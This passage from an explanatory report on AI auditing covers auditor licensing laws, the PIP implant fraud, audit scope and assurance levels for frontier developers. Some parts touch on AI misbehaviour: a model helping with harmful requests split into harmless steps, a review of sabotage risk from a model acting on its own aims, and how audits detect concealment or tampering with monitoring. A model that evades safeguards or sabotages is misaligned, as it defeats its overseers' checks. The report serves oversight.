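| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body |

Under internal control, the provider checks its own quality management and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration that the system conforms, and adds the CE marking. The marking on a hiring tool therefore doesn't show that an outsider has examined it. On a biometric system it might, depending on which route the provider took. For biometric systems used by police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public supervisory authority acts in place of the notified body.

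### The PIP breast implants

A certified manufacturer can deceive a notified body for years, as the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) did. Its notified body, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, had approved PIP's quality system. The approved design used medical-grade silicone gel, but PIP filled many implants with cheaper industrial silicone. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then an estimated 300,000 women in 65 countries had PIP implants. A French court convicted the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud in 2013.

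According to the EU Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It never inspected the company's business records or had the implants examined. PIP's staff could hide the industrial silicone before the inspectors arrived.

A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, and the German courts asked the Court of Justice what duties the company had as a notified body. The court ruled in February 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court also found that the notified body's role was to protect patients, but left it to national law whether a patient could claim damages.

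Schmitt lost in Germany's Federal Court of Justice that June because TÜV Rheinland had received no such warning. In 2020, in a case brought by a health insurer, the same court ruled that a notified body can be liable for harm to patients if it breaches its duties. It sent the case back to a lower court.

French judges were harder on TÜV Rheinland. In 2018 the Court of Cassation, France's highest civil court, overturned a ruling in the firm's favour because the lower court had not properly considered what checking PIP's purchase records would have revealed. PIP had bought far too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it sold. The Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

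The 2017 ruling requires a certifier to investigate once it has grounds for suspicion, which is a weakness because a certifier that never opens the purchase records is less likely to find such grounds. The EU has since changed its medical device law to require notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

A hiring-tool vendor could deceive an auditor much as PIP did, by showing the auditor a version that runs on an expensive foundation model and sending real applications to a cheaper one. The model supplier's invoices would probably expose this, as the gel purchases would have exposed PIP. But the auditor would have to ask for the invoices, and approval makes that more likely only if the approving body checks that auditors do it.

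Stricter approval can also create a shortage of auditors. After the PIP breast implant scandal, the EU tightened the requirements for both notified bodies and devices, and too few bodies qualified in time. In 2023 it had to give manufacturers of existing devices until 2027 or 2028 to get new certificates. The AI Act could lead to a similar shortage for biometric systems, but most other providers would avoid it because the Act lets them assess their own systems through internal control.

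### California's two laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both of California's auditor laws on 9 September 2026 (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). SB 813 creates a status that good auditors can apply for, and AB 1405 creates a register that some auditors must join. The state's Government Operations Agency runs both.

Under SB 813, the agency designates an auditor as an independent verification organisation (IVO) if the auditor has shown expertise in assessing AI risks. The enacted text, which CalMatters reproduces, requires applicants to describe their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider applicants' technical staff, handling of conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess, though those companies may pay them at market rates.

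The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. The grounds it has to consider include:

- failure to follow appropriate standards
- false statements in the application or in audit reports
- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- inadequate documentation
- lapses in cybersecurity

An earlier version of the law would have had the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and a company sued over a certified model could have used the certificate as a defence. A later version would only have had the court presume that the company had taken reasonable care, unless the other side proved otherwise. In the enacted law, an audit under a recognised standard is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. If a rejected applicant sues the hiring-tool vendor, the vendor can show the court its audit, and the applicant's lawyer can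 challenge it.

Registering under AB 1405 is easy. The auditor submits its business details, a list of the laws it audits against, any accreditations, a description of its services in at most 500 words, and its standard operating procedure, with trade secrets removed. Registration requires no examination, and the agency's website must state prominently that it is not an endorsement. An employer can learn from the registration that the auditor exists and which standards it says it follows.

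The rules on conduct are more demanding. The final text from CalMatters requires the audit team to have, between them, the skills the audit needs. It also prohibits:

- auditing with a financial, business or employment interest that would reasonably be expected to impair independence
- auditing a system or control that the auditor materially designed, built or operated for the client
- assigning someone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the client within the past 12 months
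- seeking or accepting a job with the client while taking part in the audit

An auditor could still sell advice to the vendor on an unrelated matter if this would not reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence. It could also start work for the vendor the day after the audit ends, because the legislature removed a 12-month waiting period that was in an earlier draft.

Any individual can use the agency's website to report misconduct by a registered auditor. The law protects auditors' employees who report misconduct from retaliation. The agency may investigate but does not have to. A violation is grounds for removal from the register and referral to the attorney general, but the auditor must first receive written notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the decision.

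Few people are in a position to complain, however. Under AB 1405, the audit report goes only to the auditee, which has little reason to object to a lenient one. A job applicant will probably never see it. The agency's best source of complaints is likely to be a worried employee at the audit firm.

Licensed accountants count as meeting AB 1405's independence and reporting rules if they follow their own profession's standards and their reports cover the required subjects. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it refers the case to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back. This avoids two sets of rules for the same firm, but the board's experience is in accounting, so it may struggle to judge whether an accountant tested a hiring tool properly.

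The register may be expensive to run. In August 2025 the Senate Appropriations Committee cited an agency estimate that an earlier draft of the law would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If fees had to cover the lower figure and 100 auditors registered (a made-up number), each would pay $50,000 a year. The law only caps fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme, so the state can charge less and cover the difference itself, and it may have to if it wants small firms to register.

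### Virginia and Congress

Virginia's HB 797 directs the legislature's technology commission to evaluate whether a framework for IVOs is feasible and what effects it would have, according to PolicyRisk's summary. The commission must then report its recommendations to legislative committees. The act does not set up the framework itself. The governor approved the act on 8 April 2026, and it took effect on 1 July, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026).

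The most detailed plan is a bill in Congress. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act. Rep. Obernolte's office (2026) announced on 23 July that the two representatives and four colleagues had introduced a bill based on that draft, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill treats two groups of developers differently.

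A developer with gross revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework. The auditor would need "demonstrated competence" but no licence. The audit report's required contents match the Illinois list almost word for word.

A developer with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period would also have to hire a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework is good enough. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would grant the licences. Each applicant would submit a plan describing its methods, its staff's qualifications, its subcontractors and how it would keep up with changes in AI. Before granting a licence, the under secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of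 the plan is adequate.

An IVO would lose its licence if its plan proved misleading, if it stopped following the plan, if it lost its independence, or if its methods became obsolete. It would also lose the licence if the models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it could show that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to act. This exception would give the IVO a good reason to document the problems it finds.

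The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, would report every year on the market for IVOs and their independence from the industry. The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers for third-party audits of catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists the Illinois act among the laws this provision targets. AB 1405 might survive because it regulates auditors rather than developers.

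OpenAI supports parts of the bill. CBS News reported on 15 September that the company had not previously endorsed a federal requirement for third-party assessment (*OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). By 17 September, none of the AI bills that had cleared committee during the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

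Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. The bill would require outside evaluators to assess developers for catastrophic risk. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. In June, Anthropic's policy framework had recommended published standards for evaluators and "exploring a licensing system", according to the California Assembly privacy committee's analysis of SB 813.

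*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state laws, which it called "not precise enough". Hashim adds that the company suggested future proposals would address some of the other criticisms.

The two bills also differ in how much weight they give an evaluator's warning. Both require an evaluator to report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could then suspend the model by written order, which the developer could challenge. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the evaluator's opinion. A court would arguably have little reason to defer to an evaluator whose competence nobody had checked.

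### Licensing without agreed standards

The main argument for licensing is that buyers cannot recognise a good audit. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom Hashim quotes, expects unlicensed auditors to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The Gujarat experiment supports him, but the auditors who reported false readings there were certified, so formal approval is not enough.

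Opponents reply that nobody can sensibly license auditors until people agree on what a good audit is. Four business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, made this point in a letter opposing AB 1405, which the Assembly committee quotes. They described AI auditing as "virtually non-existent", with no comprehensive standards for audits or auditors' conduct and too few resources for such complex work. The chamber then opposed an earlier version of SB 813 that would have had a seven-member commission write the standards, arguing that seven people could not know enough about every industry. It preferred established standards organisations, which bring together thousands of experts but take years to produce standards.

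Both complaints have some merit. A premature licence could entrench poor methods and give the public false confidence in them. But the groups wanted standards before regulation while opposing the body that would have produced those standards soonest, and the first Illinois audits are due in 2028. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the general dilemma that early rules may entrench ineffective policies, while delay may leave society exposed to serious risks.

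One option is to license auditors without prescribing how they audit. King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, favours the FRONTIER Act because it licenses verifiers but leaves detailed technical standards out of the law. Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, also wants competing verifiers that can improve their methods and can lose their licences if their work fails in practice.

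Official approval of auditors works best for things an official can already check, such as whether an applicant employs people who understand machine learning, who pays it, and whether it did what its last report describes. Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary would also have to decide whether an applicant's methods are adequate to ensure that a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and no standard exists for deciding that.

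Judging verifiers by results is also hard when the results are rare disasters. Suppose a developer with a good verifier has a 1% chance of a catastrophic incident each year and a developer with a bad one has a 2% chance (both figures are invented). Over ten years, the chance of at least one incident is about 10% with the good verifier and 18% with the bad one. Most bad verifiers would therefore have a clean record after a decade, and a few good ones would have had an incident. A regulator would learn more from near misses, or from faults that a second assessor finds.

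Auditors of hiring tools are easier to license, because anyone with the records can recalculate the results. A regulator could give every applicant the same test records, with known errors in them, and refuse a licence to those who miss the errors. A state could start with these audits and add frontier models when there are better methods for auditing them.

The shortage of qualified auditors is the more immediate constraint on frontier audits. The FRONTIER Act's duty to hire an IVO would begin no earlier than one year after the first licence goes to an organisation with room for a client, so it would never begin if no organisation qualified. An official who wants the scheme to start will therefore be tempted to lower the licensing standard. The bill eases the shortage somewhat by letting an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists while staying responsible for the whole, so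 no single organisation would need every skill.

### An auditor of auditors

A licence shows that an auditor was competent when it applied, but someone has to review its audits to find out whether they are good. Supporters of an "auditor of auditors" want a public body, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in the United States, to do this routinely.

The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects audit firms every year if they audit more than 100 public companies, and at least every three years if they audit fewer. Its inspectors read the working papers of selected audits and decide whether the evidence supported the opinion. The board can fine a firm or bar it from auditing public companies. In its 2023 inspections, it found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence in about 46% of the audits it reviewed. The board picks many of these audits because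 they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Even so, 46% is high for a profession with licences, examinations and detailed rules.

None of the new state laws creates such a body for AI. California's agency can investigate an auditor once someone reports a violation, but AB 1405 does not provide for routine inspections. The FRONTIER Act's yearly federal report would cover the market as a whole. The under secretary would oversee IVOs, but not the unlicensed firms that do the compliance audits.

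An inspector could recheck a random sample of AI audits each year by reading the working papers and rerunning a few of the tests on the same version of the system. For the hiring tool, this might take a few days, since it mostly means recalculating selection rates from the application records. For a frontier model, the inspector would need access to the developer's systems as well as the auditor's files, and would have to recruit from the same small group of experts as the auditors and developers.

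## What an audit covers and how deeply it looks

An inspector can rerun every test in an audit, get the same results, and still miss a serious fault if the audit didn't cover the part of the company where the fault lay. Readers of an audit report therefore need to know what the auditor examined and how closely, as well as who conducted the audit.

### Four objects of an audit

Most AI audits examine a management system, a model, a deployed system or a whole company. A management system is the policies, responsibilities and routines a company uses to run its AI work. A model is the trained network, which an auditor can test apart from any product. A deployed system is a model in use, together with its instructions, filters and settings and the people who act on its output. An audit of a whole company covers all of these, plus unreleased models, computing hardware, security and how managers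 make decisions about safety.

| Object | What a clean result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Management system | The company has procedures for its AI work and follows them | Whether any product works well or treats people fairly |
| Model | The model passed the auditor's tests under the settings used | How it behaves inside products, with other instructions and tools |
| Deployed system | The system met the criteria for these users in this period | Other customers, later versions, and faults outside the criteria |
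| Whole company | The company's controls cover its main risks, including those from unreleased models | Whether a particular customer's product suits its purpose |

The employer in the hiring example would learn most from an audit of the deployed system, because that system scored its applicants. A test of the foundation model alone might show that it rates the same application differently when only the name changes. But if the vendor removes names before the model reads an application, that fault would not affect applicants.

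### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

The vendor's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate applies to its management system. The standard requires a company to decide which activities and AI systems the management system covers. Top managers must adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The company must then assess the risks of its AI systems, decide how to treat those risks, and assess how the systems could affect individuals, groups and society. It must also train staff, keep documents, monitor its own performance, carry out internal audits and correct what goes wrong.

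An annex lists 38 controls under nine headings, including controls on data quality, event logs and dealings with suppliers. A company does not have to adopt all of them. It writes a "statement of applicability", which lists the controls it has chosen and gives reasons for leaving out the rest. To understand what a vendor's certificate means, an employer needs to see both this statement and the certificate's scope, which may be limited to one office or product line.

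One control requires the company to define and document how it tests its AI systems and the criteria it applies, but the standard sets no passing score. Suppose the vendor's policy requires an impact ratio of at least 0.70 before each release. The latest version scores 0.72, an employee records the result, and a manager signs it off. An alert auditor might ask why the vendor chose 0.70 when a common US rule of thumb is 0.80. But the vendor has a procedure and has followed it, so it need not lose the certificate over the tool's result alone.

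The certificate is still useful evidence. A vendor that meets the standard should have someone responsible for complaints and a routine for correcting faults, and is more likely to notice when a new version behaves differently. But the breast-implant maker PIP also had an approved quality system, and the approval did not reveal what the company put in its implants.

Some schemes now combine a check of procedures with a test of the product. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports on one from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. It pairs a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant reports on a service company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality, with certification under the AIUC-1 standard. Desai (2026) says in *Schellman CEO* that AIUC-1 adds quarterly technical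 tests of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance. The tests should catch faults that a review of procedures would miss, provided they cover the ways customers use the agent.

### Four errors of scope

An auditor can assess one part of a company correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this happens in audits of frontier developers, and the same mistakes are possible in an audit of a hiring tool.

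"Portfolio blindness" is their name for examining only the most visible or best-behaved system. A frontier developer has many systems, including test versions, copies adapted for particular customers and internal tools. An auditor might correctly find that the public chatbot has good safeguards while the developer's own staff use a version with fewer filters and permission to change files on company servers. The same problem would arise on a smaller scale if the hiring-tool vendor submitted its standard tool for audit but had adapted a separate copy for one large retailer.

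Changes in settings can make a finding obsolete even if the model stays the same, which Brundage and colleagues call "configuration drift". Developers can change a system's instructions, filters, search sources or access to other software, or send some users' requests to a different model. Suppose an auditor tests the hiring tool in March, and in April the vendor adds an instruction to prefer recent experience. Parents returning from leave would then score lower. Even without a later change, a finding may not apply to the live product if the auditor tested a demonstration copy with different settings.

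A system can also be unsafe even when each part is safe on its own. A model may refuse a harmful request in a chat window but help with it when an agent splits the work into many harmless-looking steps. Or suppose a hiring tool's written screen passes 50% of men and 42.5% of women, an impact ratio of 0.85. A scored video interview then passes 40% of the remaining men and 34% of the remaining women, again a ratio of 0.85. Each stage meets a threshold of 0.80, but 20% of men and about 14.5% of women pass both stages, so the overall ratio is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72. Two auditors who each examined one stage could each honestly pass their stage, even though the whole process falls below the threshold.

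Testing a model alone can also make a system look more dangerous than it is, because a model with dangerous abilities may pose little risk inside a product with strong controls.

An auditor who checks only the product's security may overlook the company's most valuable assets. A developer might protect its public service with good passwords, usage limits and monitoring but leave the servers that hold its model weights exposed. Anyone who copied the weights could run the model without the safeguards the auditor had tested. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have taken AI research from at least two frontier companies. A hiring-tool vendor could have a secure login page but keep thousands of real applications in an unprotected test database.

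Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors of frontier developers should treat the whole company as the main object of the audit. They want the lead auditor to combine evidence about models and systems, computing hardware, and governance. Hardware is relevant to a safety audit because records of its use can reveal a large training run that nobody mentioned to the auditor.

That conclusion is persuasive for catastrophic risk, because one badly controlled model could cause a disaster even if the others are safe. It applies less well to the employer, which has little use for findings about the vendor's other customers. The employer needs a narrow audit that covers every part of its own hiring process.

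### Four levels of assurance

Auditors in other industries distinguish "limited" assurance from "reasonable" assurance, which requires more evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for frontier developers. An auditor could find, with high assurance, that a company's safeguards are terrible, so a high level does not mean a good result.

| Level | Duration | Main evidence | Can detect | Cannot detect | Estimated cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
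|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Tests of several model versions; selected documents; interviews with key staff; company statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in policies; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; hidden systems; deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Available |
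| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some internal model information; logs and decision records; interviews across departments; repeats of some company tests | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full model internals; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs; material misstatements | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties; compromised hardware suppliers | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
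| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; unannounced inspections; several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues call the costs loose estimates with very high uncertainty. They also assumed that large investments would begin soon when they estimated dates for the top two levels. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

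Auditors can report different kinds of conclusions at the first two levels. At AAL-1, after three weeks of tests, an auditor might report finding no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor might report having repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that managers followed the release procedure. The AAL-1 conclusion depends heavily on how hard the auditor looked, and Brundage and colleagues concede that some other professions would not call such a short engagement an audit.

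The step from AAL-2 to AAL-3 is larger. Auditors at the lower two levels look mainly for mistakes and carelessness and assume the company is not actively deceiving them, so an auditor at AAL-2 would probably miss a well-run fraud like PIP's. At AAL-3, the auditor can examine any part of the company, and Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the auditee to pay for the audit. AAL-4 borrows from the verification of arms-control treaties. Brundage and colleagues suggest the United States and China might one day need it to check each other's compliance with an AI safety agreement.

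Cost is a weak argument against AAL-2 for the largest developers. Illinois requires audits only of frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million audit would cost any of them less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The shortage of qualified auditors is a more serious obstacle.

A weakness of the scheme is that it uses one number for both how deeply the auditor looked and how much of the company the audit covered. An auditor who spent six months with full access to one model and never asked about the others would not fit any of the four levels. A reader therefore needs the written scope as well as the level.

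### Early audits of frontier developers

Brundage and colleagues count a review by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, among the first AAL-1 audits. METR reviewed a pilot report on sabotage risk that Anthropic published in October 2025, mainly about its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic considered whether the model might act on harmful aims of its own in ways that could contribute to a later catastrophe, and argued that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. METR examined the argument and its evidence and agreed with the overall conclusion, but disagreed with parts of the reasoning.

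The review shows that in a short audit, outsiders who know the subject can find a weak step in a company's argument and publish their disagreement. But the review dealt with one kind of risk and relied heavily on information from Anthropic, so it gives much less assurance about the company's other risks or about facts that Anthropic might have left out. *Frontier AI Auditing* classifies the review as an audit, but three of its contributors work at METR, so that classification is not entirely independent.

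No auditor appears to have publicly reported an audit at AAL-2 by early December 2026, although Brundage and colleagues had expected the level to become feasible by the middle of the year. They said AAL-2 would first need more standardised methods and better ways to protect companies' secrets. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September could get much of the access that AAL-2 requires, but they would still have to reproduce company tests, check that the models they examine are the ones in use, and compare written policy with what staff do.

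The Illinois law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but does not set an assurance level, so two developers could probably satisfy it with audits of quite different depth.

### Following procedures and reducing risk

An auditor can ask whether a company did what it promised or whether what it did worked. Illinois mainly requires the first. The act passed by the Illinois General Assembly tells the auditor to report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section on safety frameworks. In practice, this means answering questions such as these:

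- Has the developer published a framework covering ten required subjects, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, protects model weights and manages risks from its own use of its models?
- Does it follow the framework?
- Has it reviewed the framework within the past year and published any material change, with a justification, within 30 days?
- Has it published a report with each new or substantially modified model, including summaries of its risk assessments and of the part outside evaluators played?
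- Has it sent the state summaries of risks from internal use, every three months or on another agreed schedule?
- Has it made materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework?

The act does not define "substantially". If a developer promised to test 12 models before release and tested one two days late, the auditor would have to decide whether this was a material deviation. The decision should depend on what that model could do. The first audits may have little conduct to examine, because the duties to follow a framework and to hire an auditor both begin on 1 January 2028.

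A larger problem is that the developer writes most of the rules. The act requires a framework to describe the developer's approach to each subject, but does not specify how low a threshold must be or how well a safeguard must work, so a developer that promises little can comply easily.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that combined the best practice from every company would have scored 54%. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and seven of the 12 scored zero for internal audit.

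Many of the commitments used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", including in commitments about pausing development. An auditor cannot show that a company broke a promise to consider something. However, Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments and acknowledge that practice may differ. A company with a vague framework may have excellent safeguards. Developers can also rewrite their frameworks before the Illinois audits begin.

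Two of the act's requirements go further than checking whether a developer kept its promises. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. The auditor may also have to examine the risk itself to judge whether public statements about it were misleading. If a developer announces that its safeguards reliably block help with biological weapons, the auditor would need some evidence that they do. The act does not say how thorough this examination of risk should be.

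The developers' voluntary commitments come closer to checking whether safeguards work. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed an accord at the White House. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that each company promised internal controls, an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls were working, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the controls should monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether models act as their developers intend). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

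The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). They have also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. Some auditors may therefore sign their contracts before they know what standards the controls must meet.

Suppose a developer has a filter to block requests for help with biological weapons. An auditor can check compliance by confirming that the filter was on all year and that staff reviewed its alerts. The auditor could also test the filter's effectiveness by sending it 1,000 disguised requests. If 30 get through, the filter has stopped 97% of them, but whether that is good enough depends on what the 30 answers contained and how many attempts a determined attacker could make. Someone has to set the standard before the test, because otherwise the company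 can call almost any result a success.

Desai criticises the accord for not defining who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise through audits of very different quality. The criticism is fair, though her firm would benefit from stricter requirements.

Illinois therefore has an enforceable duty, but a developer can meet it with a weak framework. Audits under the accord address a better question, though there is no standard for answering it. The FRONTIER Act in Congress would require the largest developers to undergo both kinds of audit.

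### Harms that catastrophe audits leave out

Critics object that audits of catastrophic risk can miss the harms people are most likely to suffer. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the harms that affect people most, or serve AI companies better than the public.

The Illinois law focuses on single incidents. If a chatbot encouraged 60 people to harm themselves in 60 separate conversations, the total would exceed the law's threshold of 50 people, but the harm would not come from a single incident.

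Brundage and colleagues want a wider scope that includes emotional dependence on AI, self-harm and similar problems alongside misuse, unintended behaviour and information security. By their comparison, California's and New York's frontier AI laws leave out these social harms, while company policies and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI cover them in part. They checked their four categories against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. The categories covered everything except incidents without frontier AI, such as those involving self-driving cars, and incidents without very significant harm, such as invented citations in a book. But their proposal is for audits of frontier developers, so it would still exclude a vendor that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model.

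There are good reasons to keep a separate audit for catastrophic risks. Society cannot learn from repeated disasters the way it can from faulty hiring tools, and a specialist in biological weapons is probably a poor judge of employment discrimination. Adding every possible harm to one audit would make it expensive and might make it shallow. A second audit, with its own criteria and specialists, would cover the other harms better than a longer list of subjects for the first.

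A separate audit can still be too narrow. The Center for Democracy and Technology cites New York City's law on hiring tools, whose scope appears to have been too limited to change employers' behaviour much. If an auditor never looked at discrimination, few people will realise this when they hear only that the developer has been "independently audited". Desai similarly notes that customers might mistake limited findings for an endorsement of the whole system.

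### A scope statement for the hiring tool

The employer can avoid most of these problems by agreeing on a precise scope before the audit begins. The statement below covers both the vendor's tool and the way the employer used it. It requires results for the whole screening process, so that two separate passes cannot hide an overall failure, and a history of settings, so the auditor can spot changes during the year. The thresholds are examples, and the employer should take legal advice on which ones to use.

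| Item | Wording |
|---|---|
| Question | Did the tool, as the employer used it, select some groups of applicants much less often than others? |
| System | Version 3 of the vendor's tool, including every foundation model, instruction, scoring rule and cut-off in use during the period, and any adaptation made for this employer |
| Period and applicants | All applications for warehouse, office and intern posts from 1 January to 31 December 2026. The auditor will count withdrawn applications separately |
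| Risks | Differences in selection by sex and ethnicity, separately and in combination; lower scores for career breaks |
| Criteria | An impact ratio of at least 0.80 for each group, at each stage and over the whole screening process. In 200 pairs of applications that differ only in a career break, the tool should make the same decision in at least 190 |
| Evidence | Original application records and scores, the history of settings, the model supplier's invoices, interviews with recruiters, and the auditor's own tests of the live version |
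| Assurance level | Moderate. The auditor will recalculate all selection rates and compare a random sample of records with the original applications. The audit may not detect records that the employer and vendor have conspired to falsify |
| Exclusions | Whether scores predict performance at work; differences by age or disability; data security; the vendor's other customers; the foundation model's catastrophic risks |
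| Changes | The auditor may widen the scope if evidence points to a related problem. The report will list every change, who asked for it and why |

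## Foundation models and the products built on them

The vendor can show the employer's auditor its instructions, scoring rules and invoices, but not how the foundation model works, because the model belongs to another company, which probably has no contract with the employer. The auditor has to decide how much of the hiring tool it can assess itself and how much it must rely on what companies further up the supply chain tell it.

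### Why each audit needs the other

A developer that sells access to a foundation model may have thousands of business customers. These customers send requests through an API, an interface that lets one program use another, and the developer seldom learns what happens to the answers. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), says that such a supplier may find it impossible to monitor every use.

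An audit of the developer therefore cannot cover the hiring tool. Even if the developer's auditor tested the model on job applications, the auditor would have to guess the vendor's instructions, the job and the employer's cut-off score. The auditor would also have to choose a legal standard, since countries define unlawful discrimination differently.

The vendor knows how its tool is used but can't see inside the foundation model. If it discovers that the tool marks down graduates of women's colleges, it can tell the model to ignore college names, but it cannot find out whether the training data caused the fault or whether membership of a women's sports club will have the same effect.

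*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) argues that auditing finished products does not rule out auditing the underlying model, because a supply chain can have checks at several stages and some risks are easier to manage at the source. If 200 vendors build on a model with a fault in its training data and only their products are audited, each vendor would have to discover the fault separately, and none could remove it.

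### The three-layer proposal

The split between auditing a model and auditing its uses comes largely from a 2023 paper in which Mökander and colleagues proposed three kinds of audit for large language models, the text-processing models behind most current chatbots. They wanted independent auditors to carry out all three.

| Audit | What the auditor examines | Access needed | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
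| Governance | The developer's procedures, its records of how it built the model, and who is responsible for what | Documents, staff, facilities and training data | A full report for managers, with parts of it for regulators and companies that build on the model |
| Model | Performance, resistance to unusual inputs, leaks of training data, truthfulness, and the training data itself | The model and its training data, but not the company's procedures | A report on the model's abilities and limits |
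| Application | Whether the product's purpose is lawful and suits the model, and how the product affects people before and after launch | Usually inputs, outputs and published information | Records of actual effects, which go back to the developer |

Audits at each layer depend on findings from the others. If a model audit found that the model misreads foreign qualifications, an application auditor would check whether the hiring tool accounts for this. If the application auditor then found that foreign graduates were still at a disadvantage, the model's developer should hear about it, and the next governance audit should check whether the developer responded.

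Model audits are the hardest of the three because the auditor has to test something with no definite purpose. Mökander and colleagues suggest testing characteristics that matter ethically, carry over to products built on the model and can be measured with existing methods, but few characteristics meet all three conditions. TruthfulQA, one of the tests they discuss, has 817 questions in 38 subject areas, but a model with a high score could still be unreliable in a specialised field. They also think discrimination depends so much on context that auditors can learn little about it from a model audit beyond causes such as biased training data.

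They would require governance and model audits for model developers and use application audits more selectively. A hiring tool is a strong candidate for an application audit, since it influences who gets a job. They decided against governance audits for companies that build on the models, because there are too many such companies. In the hiring example, this means nobody would check how the vendor manages its work, although an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could partly fill that gap.

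The paper does not test its proposal, and it acknowledges that the institutions needed to carry it out did not yet exist. The proposal also assumes that developers will cooperate with auditors.

### Who can prove what about the hiring tool

An audit of the hiring tool depends on claims that only one of the three companies can support with first-hand evidence.

| Claim | Who can support it | Evidence |
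|---|---|---|
| The same version of the model ran all year | Developer | Release records and server logs |
| The model has no known fault that affects the reading of applications | Developer | Training-data records, test results, faults reported by other customers |
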